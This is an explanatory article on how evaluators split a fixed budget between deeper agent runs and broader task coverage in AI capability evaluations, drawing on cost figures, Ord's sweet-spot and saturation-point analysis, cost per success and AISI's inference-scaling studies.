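# Deep or Broad: How to Divide a Budget for AI Capability Evaluations

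## Why must evaluators choose between depth and breadth?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. AI developers, government bodies and independent researchers run these tests on new models. The tests used to consist mostly of questions with short answers. Many now have the model act as an agent that uses tools, reads the results and carries on for minutes or hours, until it finishes a job or someone stops it. This has made evaluation so expensive that evaluators must limit how much of it they do.

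*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one attempt by OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra at a long task in a command-line terminal costs about $397 on average. An attempt by the same model at a task in *Video2World* (2026), where agents build interactive simulations from video, costs about $6, so one long run costs as much as about 66 shorter ones. At the extremes, the ratio reaches the thousands. *More compute, more capability*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), mentions a model that used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and providers bill by the token. At the same price per token, the money for a billion tokens would also cover more than 15,000 attempts at questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, under the usual limit of 64,000 tokens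 each.

The arithmetic behind the choice is a product:

total cost = number of tasks × runs per task × average cost of a run

Depth means spending more on each run, and breadth means covering more tasks, usually at a level of spending per run where extra compute adds little. With a fixed budget, more depth leaves less for breadth, and vice versa.

### How an agent evaluation works

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI published in April 2025, has 20 tasks. Each task gives an agent a machine-learning paper and asks it to write code that reproduces the paper's results from scratch. A language model on its own only produces text, so it works inside a scaffold, the set of prompts, tools and control logic that lets it open files, execute commands and keep going over many turns. A run, which many papers call a trajectory or rollout, is one continuous attempt by the agent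 at one task. After each run, the evaluators copy the code to a fresh machine and execute it. A second language model then grades the outcome against a checklist that one of the paper's original authors helped write. The 20 checklists contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items in total. Other benchmarks have simpler scoring. A coding task may come with unit tests, and a hacking task may hide a string of text, called the flag, that the agent can submit only after breaking in.

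The remaining part is the limit on each run. A token budget limits how much text a model can read and write before the evaluator stops the run. Limits on hours, turns or dollars serve the same purpose. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per run in their main experiment at AISI, with five runs per task under each set of conditions. Li and colleagues allowed three hours, citing cost.

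Evaluators need to limit the tokens used in each run because a failing agent gives no reliable sign that it has failed. In Li and colleagues' experiments, software checked the work whenever an agent declared it complete, and sent the agent back if the check failed. Of these declarations, 92% came in runs that never passed. A run ends early if it succeeds, but otherwise it can continue using tokens until it reaches the limit. Depending on the model, 83% to 99% of spending went to tasks the model never solved. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $664 per unsolved task and $101 per solved task. In *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of translating advanced mathematics into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, unsuccessful runs accounted for a smaller share of spending, 61.8%.

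The last part of a long run is also the most expensive, because the agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step. Across the 15 models in the terminal tests, the first hour accounted for 18% of the spending and 58% of the solutions. A one-hour limit would have cut spending by about four fifths and lost about two fifths of the solutions. This estimate leaves out the discount that providers give on repeated text, so the real saving would be smaller.

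*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) measures the same tradeoff in a controlled experiment on coding agents. Enforcing a token cap lowered the share of tasks solved by 20 percentage points and cut the tokens used per solved task to roughly a twelfth. Telling the agent about the cap made no more difference than adding a sentence without content. The agents were weaker than the best current ones, so the numbers may not carry over to those.

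### The capability curve

Elicitation is the work of bringing out what a model can do. Evaluators can use more compute, better tools, prompts or scaffolds, or further training. Maximal elicitation continues until more spending or effort no longer raises performance, or gets as close to that point as the evaluator's budget allows.

A single score describes a model badly because the score changes with the amount spent. AISI instead recommends a capability curve, which plots performance on a set of tasks against the compute allowed per run. *metrics of model ability* (2026), a note from the evaluation organisation METR, describes a more general version that plots score against expenditure in money, time or tokens. The budget can go into one long attempt, which gives the agent room to find and repair its mistakes, or into several shorter attempts, one of which may succeed.

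AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that scores on its hacking tasks rise by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles. If going from 5 to 10 million tokens adds a few points, the next few points take another 10 million tokens and the few after that another 20 million. Eventually, scores plateau. An economical evaluator will look for the sweet spot, where the cost per unit of performance is lowest, or for the saturation point, where the plateau begins.

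If the curve is still rising when the evaluator stops, the score is a lower bound on the model's capability. A flat curve is harder to interpret because it can reflect a limit of either the model or the test. In a joint testing exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a much larger token budget barely improved one model's success on Cybench, a set of hacking problems. That model may have used up the extra tokens without making progress, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that turn caps, timeouts and poor handling of long histories can also flatten a curve.

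### What the evaluation is for

How far up the curve to go depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do with ample resources needs depth. A few hard tasks may be enough, since one genuine success shows that the task is within reach. McFadyen and colleagues note that the expensive end of the curve is informative about well-resourced actors, while the cheap end is informative about misuse by people with little money. Their budgets were ten to a thousand times the usual ones, but they still present the results as a lower bound because they used only simple techniques and did not tune a scaffold to each benchmark.

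The number of tasks matters most when the goal is to estimate average performance. GPT-6 Astra solved 37 of the 77 terminal tasks, or 48%. If those tasks are treated as a random sample from a larger pool of similar work, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, and a longer time limit would barely narrow it. With 341 tasks, the number in *AutoformBench*, the margin would be about 5 points. The evaluator still has to choose a budget for each task, and the natural choice is what an ordinary user would pay.

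Ranking models mostly calls for breadth too, since neighbours on a leaderboard often differ by a handful of tasks. (GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 32 of the 77 tasks solved.) But a ranking at a tight time limit partly measures speed, so the order can change with the limit. With one hour per task instead of three, Hunyuan hy4 would have come ninth rather than fourth in the terminal tests, largely because it takes more than two minutes per step.

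To track a trend, an evaluator has to repeat the same tasks under the same rules for each generation of models, so any extra money spent on depth has to be spent again each time. This makes a low fixed budget attractive. But AISI found that newer models gain more from extra compute than older ones do, so a low budget can understate both how capable frontier models are and how fast they are improving.

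The choice is especially awkward when evaluators must decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, treat such tests as an early warning for developers and governments, who may tie their policies to the results. The tests also provide evidence for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises on which these arguments often rest: that a model which does not demonstrate a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it, and that evaluators will see precursors before the dangerous capability arrives.

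Evaluators need depth to find undemonstrated capabilities, because a failure at a small budget is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Evaluators also need breadth to find precursors, since nobody knows beforehand which precursor will appear first or in what field. A safety team with one budget has to divide it between the two.

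### What the bills come to

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a public comparison of AI agents, reports its costs in unusual detail. The team tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each on average. These are prices from September 2025, when Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 were among the strongest models tested. Testing one agent cost $13 on average on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on the most expensive, a set of web tasks called Online Mind2Web. The team did not test Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. The choice of scaffold also affects cost. On the same web tasks, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and another cost $171, though their scores differed by only two percentage points.

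PaperBench costs far more per run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a community article, puts the total cost of evaluating one agent at about $9,500. That figure is for o1, an OpenAI model already a generation old when GPT-5 appeared. It consists mainly of $400 per paper for running the agent and $66 per paper for grading by another model, o3-mini, plus GPU time.

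Figures from late 2026 show what has happened since. The averages per run in this table are simple divisions.

| Source | Models | Runs | Bill | Average per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | nine, up to Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | 21,730 | about $40,000 | $1.84 |
| Hugging Face, on PaperBench | o1 | 20 | about $9,500 | $475 |
| *Video2World* | nine agents, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra | 1,998 | about $9,700 | $4.85 |
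| *AutoformBench* | nine, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra | 3,069 | $125,606 | $41 |
| Li and colleagues | Hunyuan hy4 | 77 | about $285 | $3.71 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 77 | about $30,581 | $397 |

One pass by one model over 77 tasks now costs three quarters of what the whole leaderboard cost in 2025. Hunyuan hy4, the cheap alternative in the table, still solved 15 of the tasks against GPT-6 Astra's 37, for less than a hundredth of the money. Hunyuan hy4 is a Tencent model, and several of the benchmark's authors work at Tencent. In *EarthVerse* (2026), a test of scientific agents on natural hazards, costs ranged from $43 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to $3,272 for Claude Fable 5. Price was again a poor guide to quality, as GPT-5.6 Terra achieved about 98% of the larger GPT-5.6 Sol's score at 44% of the cost.

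Most of these sums pay for a single attempt at each task. Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times would raise the cost of the leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of one agent on PaperBench to more than $75,000. These figures are projections at constant prices, not actual spending. The article argues for repeated runs because an agent that succeeds once may not succeed reliably. It cites τ-bench, a customer-service test, where the success rate falls from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed in all eight. Running GPT-6 Astra eight times on the terminal tasks would cost about $245,000.

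Repeated runs are easy to drop. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, follows an earlier benchmark in using one run per model. It gives two reasons for this practice: a run can cost thousands of dollars per model, and an average over more than 300 tasks should vary little. The second reason is sound for an average, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the model can do one particular dangerous task, since a single failure at that task may be bad luck.

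A single deep run need not be expensive. With the models of late 2025, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI attributes the expense to scale, because a reliable estimate of the ceiling takes many tasks and several attempts at each. The terminal tests suggest that with the most expensive model of 2026, a single run has also become a significant expense.

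### Where the question comes from

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI, asked METR for the cost data behind its benchmarks to find out what an hour of an agent's work costs and whether that cost was rising. His essay on the subject was one of a series that the Effective Altruism Forum opened for debate on 2 February 2026 in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). Paolo Bova of Teesside University replied the same day. He had worked on early warning from dangerous-capability tests and, in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, had modelled how far such tests fall behind the systems they are supposed to cover.

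Bova asked when it is better to run a few very expensive safety evaluations to elicit a model's maximum capabilities, and when it is better to run more evaluations near the plateau. He presumed that a mix was best and asked how to find a good one, what Ord would recommend to a developer's safety team, and what this might mean for the evaluations developers must run. He also asked whether running the agents would make up a growing share of the total cost of safety evaluations, including researchers' time.

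Ord replied that he didn't "have much insight on the question of ideal mixes". On the share of costs, he guessed that the amount of compute evaluators can usefully apply to safety evaluations probably grows faster each year than staff numbers sustainably can. He based this on what he called a noisy trend in limited METR data, and he thought METR's tasks, which get longer with every generation of models, might be affected more by rising compute costs than other safety tests are.

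The guess matters for the choice between depth and breadth because the two use staff differently. Doubling a token limit takes almost no staff time, whereas creating a new task can take a lot. Each PaperBench checklist took several weeks and involved one of the original paper's authors. If compute does outgrow staff, depth will become easier to add than breadth, whether or not evaluators need it more. Automation could change that. Li and colleagues produced 30 of their 31 new tasks by taking working scientific or engineering software, publishing examples of its behaviour and asking agents to rebuild it, which is much less work than designing each task by hand. The method suits tasks that have a working original to check against, and it is unclear how many dangerous capabilities can be tested this way.

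## Where are a model's sweet spot and saturation point?

Both terms in Bova's question come from Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published in December 2025. The essay builds on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's page for GPT-5 had a chart of time horizon against cost, with one curve for human software engineers and one for each of several AI models. The human curve is nearly straight because an eight-hour job costs about eight times as much as a one-hour job, while the models' curves climb and then flatten.

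### Ord's construction

Let h(c) be the time horizon that a model reaches when the evaluator spends c dollars on each attempt. Then:

hourly cost = c / h(c)

The hours are how long the job would take a person, so an agent that does a two-hour job for $6 costs $3 an hour, however quickly it works.

METR's chart has logarithmic scales on both axes, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and cheaper lines lie further left. For each model, Ord drew the line that just touches the curve. The point of contact is the sweet spot, where the model's hourly cost is lowest. In calculus terms, c / h(c) reaches its minimum where

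c × h′(c) / h(c) = 1

The left side is the elasticity, the percentage by which the horizon grows when spending grows by 1%. The elasticity is above 1 below the sweet spot, so the horizon grows faster than spending until that point and more slowly after it.

The curve flattens gradually, so the saturation point has to be set by convention. Ord put it where the elasticity has fallen to 0.1, meaning that a 10% rise in cost lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He called the number "somewhat arbitrary" and said any other definition would be too.

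### A worked example

Suppose a model has the curve h(c) = 4c² / (c² + 25), with h in hours and c in dollars. Its horizon approaches four hours but never reaches it. The elasticity is 50 / (c² + 25), which equals 1 at $5 and 0.1 at about $21.80.

| Cost per attempt | Time horizon | Hourly cost | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 0.8 hours | $3.13 | 1.6 |
| $5 (sweet spot) | 2 hours | $2.50 | 1 |
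| $10 | 3.2 hours | $3.13 | 0.4 |
| $21.80 (saturation point) | 3.8 hours | $5.74 | 0.1 |
| $50 | 3.96 hours | $12.63 | 0.02 |
| $100 | 3.99 hours | $25.06 | 0.005 |

The saturation point costs 4.4 times as much as the sweet spot and gives a horizon 1.9 times as long. The first two hours of horizon cost $2.50 per hour, and the next 1.8 hours cost over $9 per hour.

The choice of threshold is arbitrary, and it affects the budget much more than the measured horizon. With a threshold of 0.2 instead of 0.1, the saturation point would be at $15 and 3.6 hours. With 0.05, it would be at about $31 and 3.9 hours. Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 roughly doubles the cost but lengthens the horizon by 8%.

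Ord makes a small mistake in the essay when he describes the sweet spot as the point where diminishing marginal returns set in. That is the inflection point of the curve on ordinary axes, which in this example is at $2.89. Beyond it, each extra dollar buys less than the one before but still more than the average dollar so far, so the hourly cost keeps falling until $5. An evaluator who stops at the first sign of slowing will therefore stop too early even to reach the sweet spot.

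### What Ord read off the chart

The models on the chart are now well behind the frontier, but few published cost curves cover so many models at once. At their sweet spots, xAI's Grok 4 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 each cost $0.40 per hour of human work, while OpenAI's o3 cost $40. Ord's figure for a human engineer was $120 at best.

Costs near the top of the curves were much higher. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour at the start of its final plateau, 32 times its lowest rate. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, nearly three times the human rate. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. That is roughly $10 and $240 per task, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. These are prices per attempt. A model fails half of its attempts at its time horizon, so if failures cost as much as successes, each completed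 task there costs twice the price of an attempt.

Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's models looked so expensive next to those from Anthropic and xAI. METR's page suggested that the prices for OpenAI's models were still estimates based on o1, an earlier model, and Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower. A later METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest. If the prices are wrong by a constant factor, the shape of o3's curve is still right, including the roughly ninefold rise in hourly cost from sweet spot to full horizon, but the comparison with human wages is unreliable.

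Some curves also turn upward at the end. Ord attributes this to models that wait until the last moment to submit an answer, so they must have been making progress while the curve looked flat. A saturation point read from such a curve may therefore come too soon. METR originally published the chart to show that it might have stopped GPT-5 too early.

Ord had first hoped to skip the curves and divide METR's total bill for each model by what the model achieved. METR told him this wouldn't work. Its headline figures are meant to show the best performance a model can reach at any cost, so it runs each model until performance has levelled off and accepts that it will sometimes spend many times more than necessary. At other times its spending is barely enough to reach the plateau. On the worked curve, an evaluator who spent $100 per attempt would measure the ceiling almost perfectly, at 3.99 hours,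 but would put the hourly cost at $25, more than four times the figure at the saturation point.

More spending can lower accuracy, contrary to what the discussion so far has assumed. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models in four domains, started each agent afresh for every budget and made it keep working until the budget ran out. Accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, and sometimes it fell from the start. Chance variation between runs made the plateau hard to locate from a single run. McFadyen and colleagues count a run as a success from its first correct answer onward, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one, so their curves cannot fall. When they counted only the last answer in runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks.

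### Cost per success

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, looks for the cheapest point in a different way. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes this measure:

expected cost per success = total cost of all runs / number of successful runs

The expected cost per success equals the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. If attempts are independent, it is also the average amount someone would spend retrying until one succeeds. In one of Irregular's challenges, which involved a misused cryptographic scheme, a model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each. The expected cost per success was only $224, even though the success rate sounds harmless. In a harder challenge, which required moving through a network and exploiting a recently disclosed flaw, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success.

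AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success on sets of difficult tasks at a range of limits on each run. As the limit increased, the cost per success fell at first because more runs succeeded, then rose because the extra money mostly prolonged runs that were going to fail anyway. Irregular's network challenge seems to lie on the rising side. Successful runs cost $7.15 on average, while failed runs could continue for up to 1,000 steps. A limit of about $14 per run would have kept at least half of the successes, since no more than half can have cost twice the average or more. Even if it had kept only half, the cost per success would have been below $690.

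The dip in this curve is closely related to Ord's sweet spot. The dip occurs where a 1% rise in average spending produces a 1% rise in the success rate. But Ord varies the task length at a fixed 50% success rate, while Irregular varies the success rate on a fixed set of tasks. Irregular's measure also counts failures, so it is the better guide to what an attacker would pay for a particular result.

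The cost per success can be very imprecise when successes are rare. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If that was the count, a 95% confidence interval for the cost per success runs from about $190 to about $38,000. With no successes, the measure is undefined, and Irregular asks evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up, because a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2.

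Irregular limits the measure to threats from attackers who can try many targets, retry freely and need only occasional success. A state-backed group targeting one well-defended system may get only a few attempts before it alerts the defenders, so its chance of success on each attempt matters more than the price.

### A test for the plateau

McFadyen and colleagues needed a rule for deciding whether a curve had levelled off by the time they stopped. They compared the score y at the token cap with the score at half the cap:

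growth at the cap = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

The result is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They classify a result below 1 as weak remaining growth and present this cut-off as a descriptive convention. A curve falls below the cut-off only if the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points, since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3.

This is a strict test. On a benchmark with 100 tasks and five runs per task, each success in the second half of the budget adds 0.2 points, so two late successes in 500 runs are enough to count as continued growth. On small sets, the verdict can depend on one lucky or unlucky run. The team's FrontierMath set, which tests expert-level mathematics, has only 12 tasks, so a single late success in 60 runs is enough to count as growth.

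Two models can also meet the condition for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much newer Claude Mythos Preview both levelled off on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps. The team thinks Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it could get no further, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps.

The AISI test finds the point where more spending has almost stopped changing the result, which comes far later than Ord's saturation point, where more spending becomes poor value. Suppose the worked curve above showed a success rate climbing towards 100% instead of a horizon climbing towards four hours. At Ord's saturation point of $21.80, the model would succeed 95% of the time. But the last doubling of spending would have raised the rate from 83%, which is growth of 41 points per tenfold increase. Growth would fall below 1 point per tenfold increase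 only at about $157, seven times as much as Ord's saturation point.

Neither helps with a curve that never flattens. METR's note on metrics points out that a score "at the plateau" is undefined for such a curve, and suggests reporting the returns to spending instead, for example as an elasticity.

### Are frontier costs rising?

When Ord plotted the models' sweet spots together, those with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. The saturation points showed a similar pattern. He concluded that there was "moderate evidence" that the cost of reaching METR's time horizons is growing exponentially, even per hour. If so, part of METR's trend comes from spending that can't keep growing, and practical use of agents will fall further behind the trend. Six weeks later, in the forum thread he hosted with Tremlett, he called the same result only "weak evidence". He had also compared costs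 only with horizons, and listed a comparison with release dates as still to be done.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, disputes the conclusion. Redwood argues that agents may use more compute simply because they now do bigger jobs, which would also cost more if humans did them. Progress becomes unsustainable only if agents use more compute relative to the cost of having humans do the same job. Redwood expects a typical model's horizon to grow in proportion to spending at first and then level off, with proportional growth lasting longer for better models. It allows for exceptions, such as the advances behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post states that its curves are invented, so they illustrate the hypothesis but don't test it.

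If Redwood is right about the shape of the curve, the sweet spot is a range rather than a single point, because the hourly cost stays the same while spending grows in proportion to horizon. An evaluator should then choose the upper end of that range, which gives the longest horizon at the lowest hourly cost.

Ord's hourly cost already adjusts for the size of the job, so the disagreement is about whether that hourly cost is rising. A separate Redwood Research analysis found no rise in the ratio of agent costs to human costs. It also found that the trend in time horizons barely slows when spending is capped at 1/32 of the human cost. If human work costs $120 an hour, that cap is $3.75 an hour. On Ord's readings, o3 costs more than ten times that even at its sweet spot, so either o3 drops out of the capped trend or the chart overstated its price, as Ord suspected.

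Data from AISI mostly favour Redwood. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each task with the time a skilled human would take. It reports that tokens grow as a power of human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. At 1.0, tokens grow in proportion to human time, and at 0.7, a task ten times as long needs about five times the tokens. But AISI's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's, which implies much steeper growth. The data also describe the successful run that used the fewest tokens across all models, whereas Ord's higher figures describe single models near their limits.

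Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that Ord looked only at models that were state of the art at release, and that the price of a given capability falls quickly afterwards.

METR has since measured cost curves for newer models on one narrow problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In a July 2026 post, METR (2026) defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a human make equal progress. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. METR estimated from interviews with two prolific contributors that each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that survived a recheck, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had expenditure horizons in the thousands of dollars. On this problem, newer models stayed competitive with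 humans up to larger budgets, which fits Redwood's account better than Ord's. The evidence is still thin, because METR made only six long runs and experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost in most of them.

The case that hourly costs are rising is therefore weak. Evaluators still face rising bills, because even at a constant hourly cost, doubling a model's time horizon doubles the cost of testing it on tasks of that length.

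### The cheapest point and the ceiling

Work is cheapest at the sweet spot, but even a buyer may have good reason to go past it. On the worked curve, someone who would otherwise pay a human $120 an hour saves $235 by using the agent at its sweet spot. Spending about $28 instead, past the saturation point, saves about $437. Both figures ignore failed attempts. The extra hours of work cost more than the first two but far less than a human would.

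The sweet spot can badly mislead an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do. AISI suggests that finding the dip in cost per success "can maximise capability estimation without overspending". That advice conflicts with AISI's own finding that success rates on its hacking tasks rise by about the same amount with every doubling of the budget. On such a curve, cost per success is lowest at a very small budget.

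AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Suppose its success rate rises by the same number of points with each doubling of the budget in between, and every run uses its whole budget. The model then needs the fewest tokens per success at a budget of about 2.9 million, where it succeeds 8% of the time and uses about 37 million tokens per success on average. At the 50-million limit, it uses about 167 million. The smaller budget is right for estimating what an attacker with little money could achieve by retrying, but its 8% success rate is far too low as an estimate of the model's ceiling. Even 30% is only a lower bound, since the success rate at 50 million tokens is still rising by about 18 points per tenfold increase in budget.

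## How much capability do modest budgets miss?

Testing on a modest budget can understate a model's score by more than ten percentage points on one benchmark and by almost nothing on another. McFadyen and colleagues measured this shortfall in June 2026 on seven benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge and hacking.

### The AISI study

The main experiment compared six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Each model attempted up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. These were TerminalBench (jobs in a command-line terminal), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects), HealthBench (conversations about medical problems), FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. The team added earlier AISI data on a suite of 71 short hacking challenges and on The Last Ones, the simulated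 network attack. This brought the total to 12 models, though only Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 attempted all seven benchmarks.

In the main experiment, every agent worked in the same simple scaffold. When an agent's history grew past 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older parts with a summary, so a run could continue beyond the model's normal memory limit. An agent could also keep working after submitting an answer and submit again, up to 999 times. In half of the runs, the agent learned whether each answer was correct, while in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. The team made five runs per task under each condition. A run ended early if a second model judged that the agent had submitted equivalent answers three or more times in a row.

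The table shows the average gain from the usual published budget to the largest budget tested. Where published budgets vary, the gain starts from the top of the range. The last column divides the gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual published budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
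| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points because the team extended its budget by little more than a third. Its score rose nearly as fast per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. HealthBench, by contrast, gained only a third of a point at 625 times the usual budget.

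The two largest average gains are also the least certain. Their spreads are nearly as large as the gains, and the FrontierMath set is so small that solving one more task in every run adds 8 points.

### Where the comparison starts

AISI's later summary of these experiments sounds very different. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI says going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro.

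Most of the discrepancy comes from the starting point. The table starts at 7.3 and 16 million tokens, so it leaves out a steep part of both curves that a comparison starting at 1 million includes. AISI's percentages also appear to be relative increases rather than percentage points. AISI reports a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam for budgets up to 5 million tokens, but the whole rise from 64,000 tokens was 11.9 points. At the largest budgets, the models solved about two thirds of the software tasks in a single run, so a relative gain of 25% would mean a rise from about 53% to 66%.

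The lower starting point is realistic for many evaluators. Agents used the 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench in 3.3 hours, the longest time limit for any task, but the median limit is 15 minutes. The 16 million tokens for SWE-Bench Pro correspond to 250 turns, but the benchmark's creators allowed only 50, or about 473,000 tokens. An evaluator who keeps to the tighter limits will miss much more capability than the table shows. McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate these token equivalents from their own runs because published evaluations seldom state their limits. Of the 61 sources they checked, 69% gave no token budget and 77% gave no time limit.

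The study may also overstate the loss, because its score at 1 million tokens counts the answers that agents had found by that point in much longer runs. METR points out that an agent that expects a short run may work differently, so it might do better with 1 million tokens than the curve implies. METR says the size of this effect is unclear. The controlled coding experiment described earlier found no real effect, but it used weaker agents.

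Limits on submissions can matter more than limits on tokens. Letting agents submit again after their first answer added 14 points on SWE-Bench Pro, while the larger budget added 0.3. Resubmission added 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 6 on FrontierMath. The table doesn't show these gains because agents could already resubmit at the usual budget. By contrast, most published evaluations that state a rule on resubmission accept only one answer.

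Because any correct answer in a run counts, these gains help users only if they can tell which answer is right. On HealthBench, some of the 14-point gain from resubmission may be luck, because the grading model was noisy and taking the best of several noisy scores raises the result even if the answers don't improve. The grading model's scores differed from those of two stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where full marks are 1.

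### Hacking tasks and the speed of progress

Hacking tasks showed some of the clearest losses from modest budgets. In the test that AISI ran with Irregular on models released up to November 2025, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Runs averaged about $10, as noted earlier, so these successes were fairly cheap to find. McFadyen and colleagues later found that all ten models they tested on the short challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

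The budget also changes how fast AI appears to be improving. AISI tracks time horizons on its short hacking challenges at an 80% success rate, rather than METR's usual 50%. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The 14-hour figure warrants caution because it exceeds the longest task in the suite, which takes 12 hours according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Only six tasks take eight hours or more. Unless AISI has added longer tasks since then, it must have extrapolated to reach 14 hours. According to the same post, models succeeded too often without the 2.5-million limit for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges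 that this understates what they can do.

For models released over the preceding year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. It had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. If a 60% steeper trend means 60% more doublings in the same time, horizons would double every 2.9 months at the larger budget and grow about seventeenfold in a year instead of sixfold. This is only an illustration, because the two estimates cover somewhat different periods. Still, the budget seems to matter more than the choice of models, since leaving any one model out of the earlier estimate kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

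Raising the token limit twentyfold made the horizon about seven times as long, an average elasticity of about 0.65. The range between the two budgets is therefore mostly past Ord's sweet spot and well short of his saturation point. This comparison is rough because it uses token limits instead of actual spending.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

A fixed budget reduces some results more than others. It tends to run out first on the longest tasks, where an agent uses more tokens because it has to inspect more files, run more commands and correct more mistakes. AISI's power law, with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, describes this increase in token use even for the successful runs that used the fewest tokens. AISI had not yet published the full analysis when it gave these figures.

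Mathematics shows a similar pattern. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares the tokens that models need per correct answer with the times of the five fastest human solvers. For GPT-5.4, tokens grew with human time raised to the power 0.644, so a problem that took people ten times as long needed about 4.4 times as many tokens. This exponent is probably too low, because the estimate covers only problems that the model solved at least half of the time and leaves out hard problems that would have taken it many attempts.

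Human time is a much weaker guide to how many tokens an agent will use on an individual task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examines 500 coding tasks that experts had sorted by how long they would take a person. The rank correlation between these ratings and the tokens agents used was only 0.32. About 7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour. An evaluator can use human time to set a rough budget for a whole group of tasks, but some short tasks will need far more.

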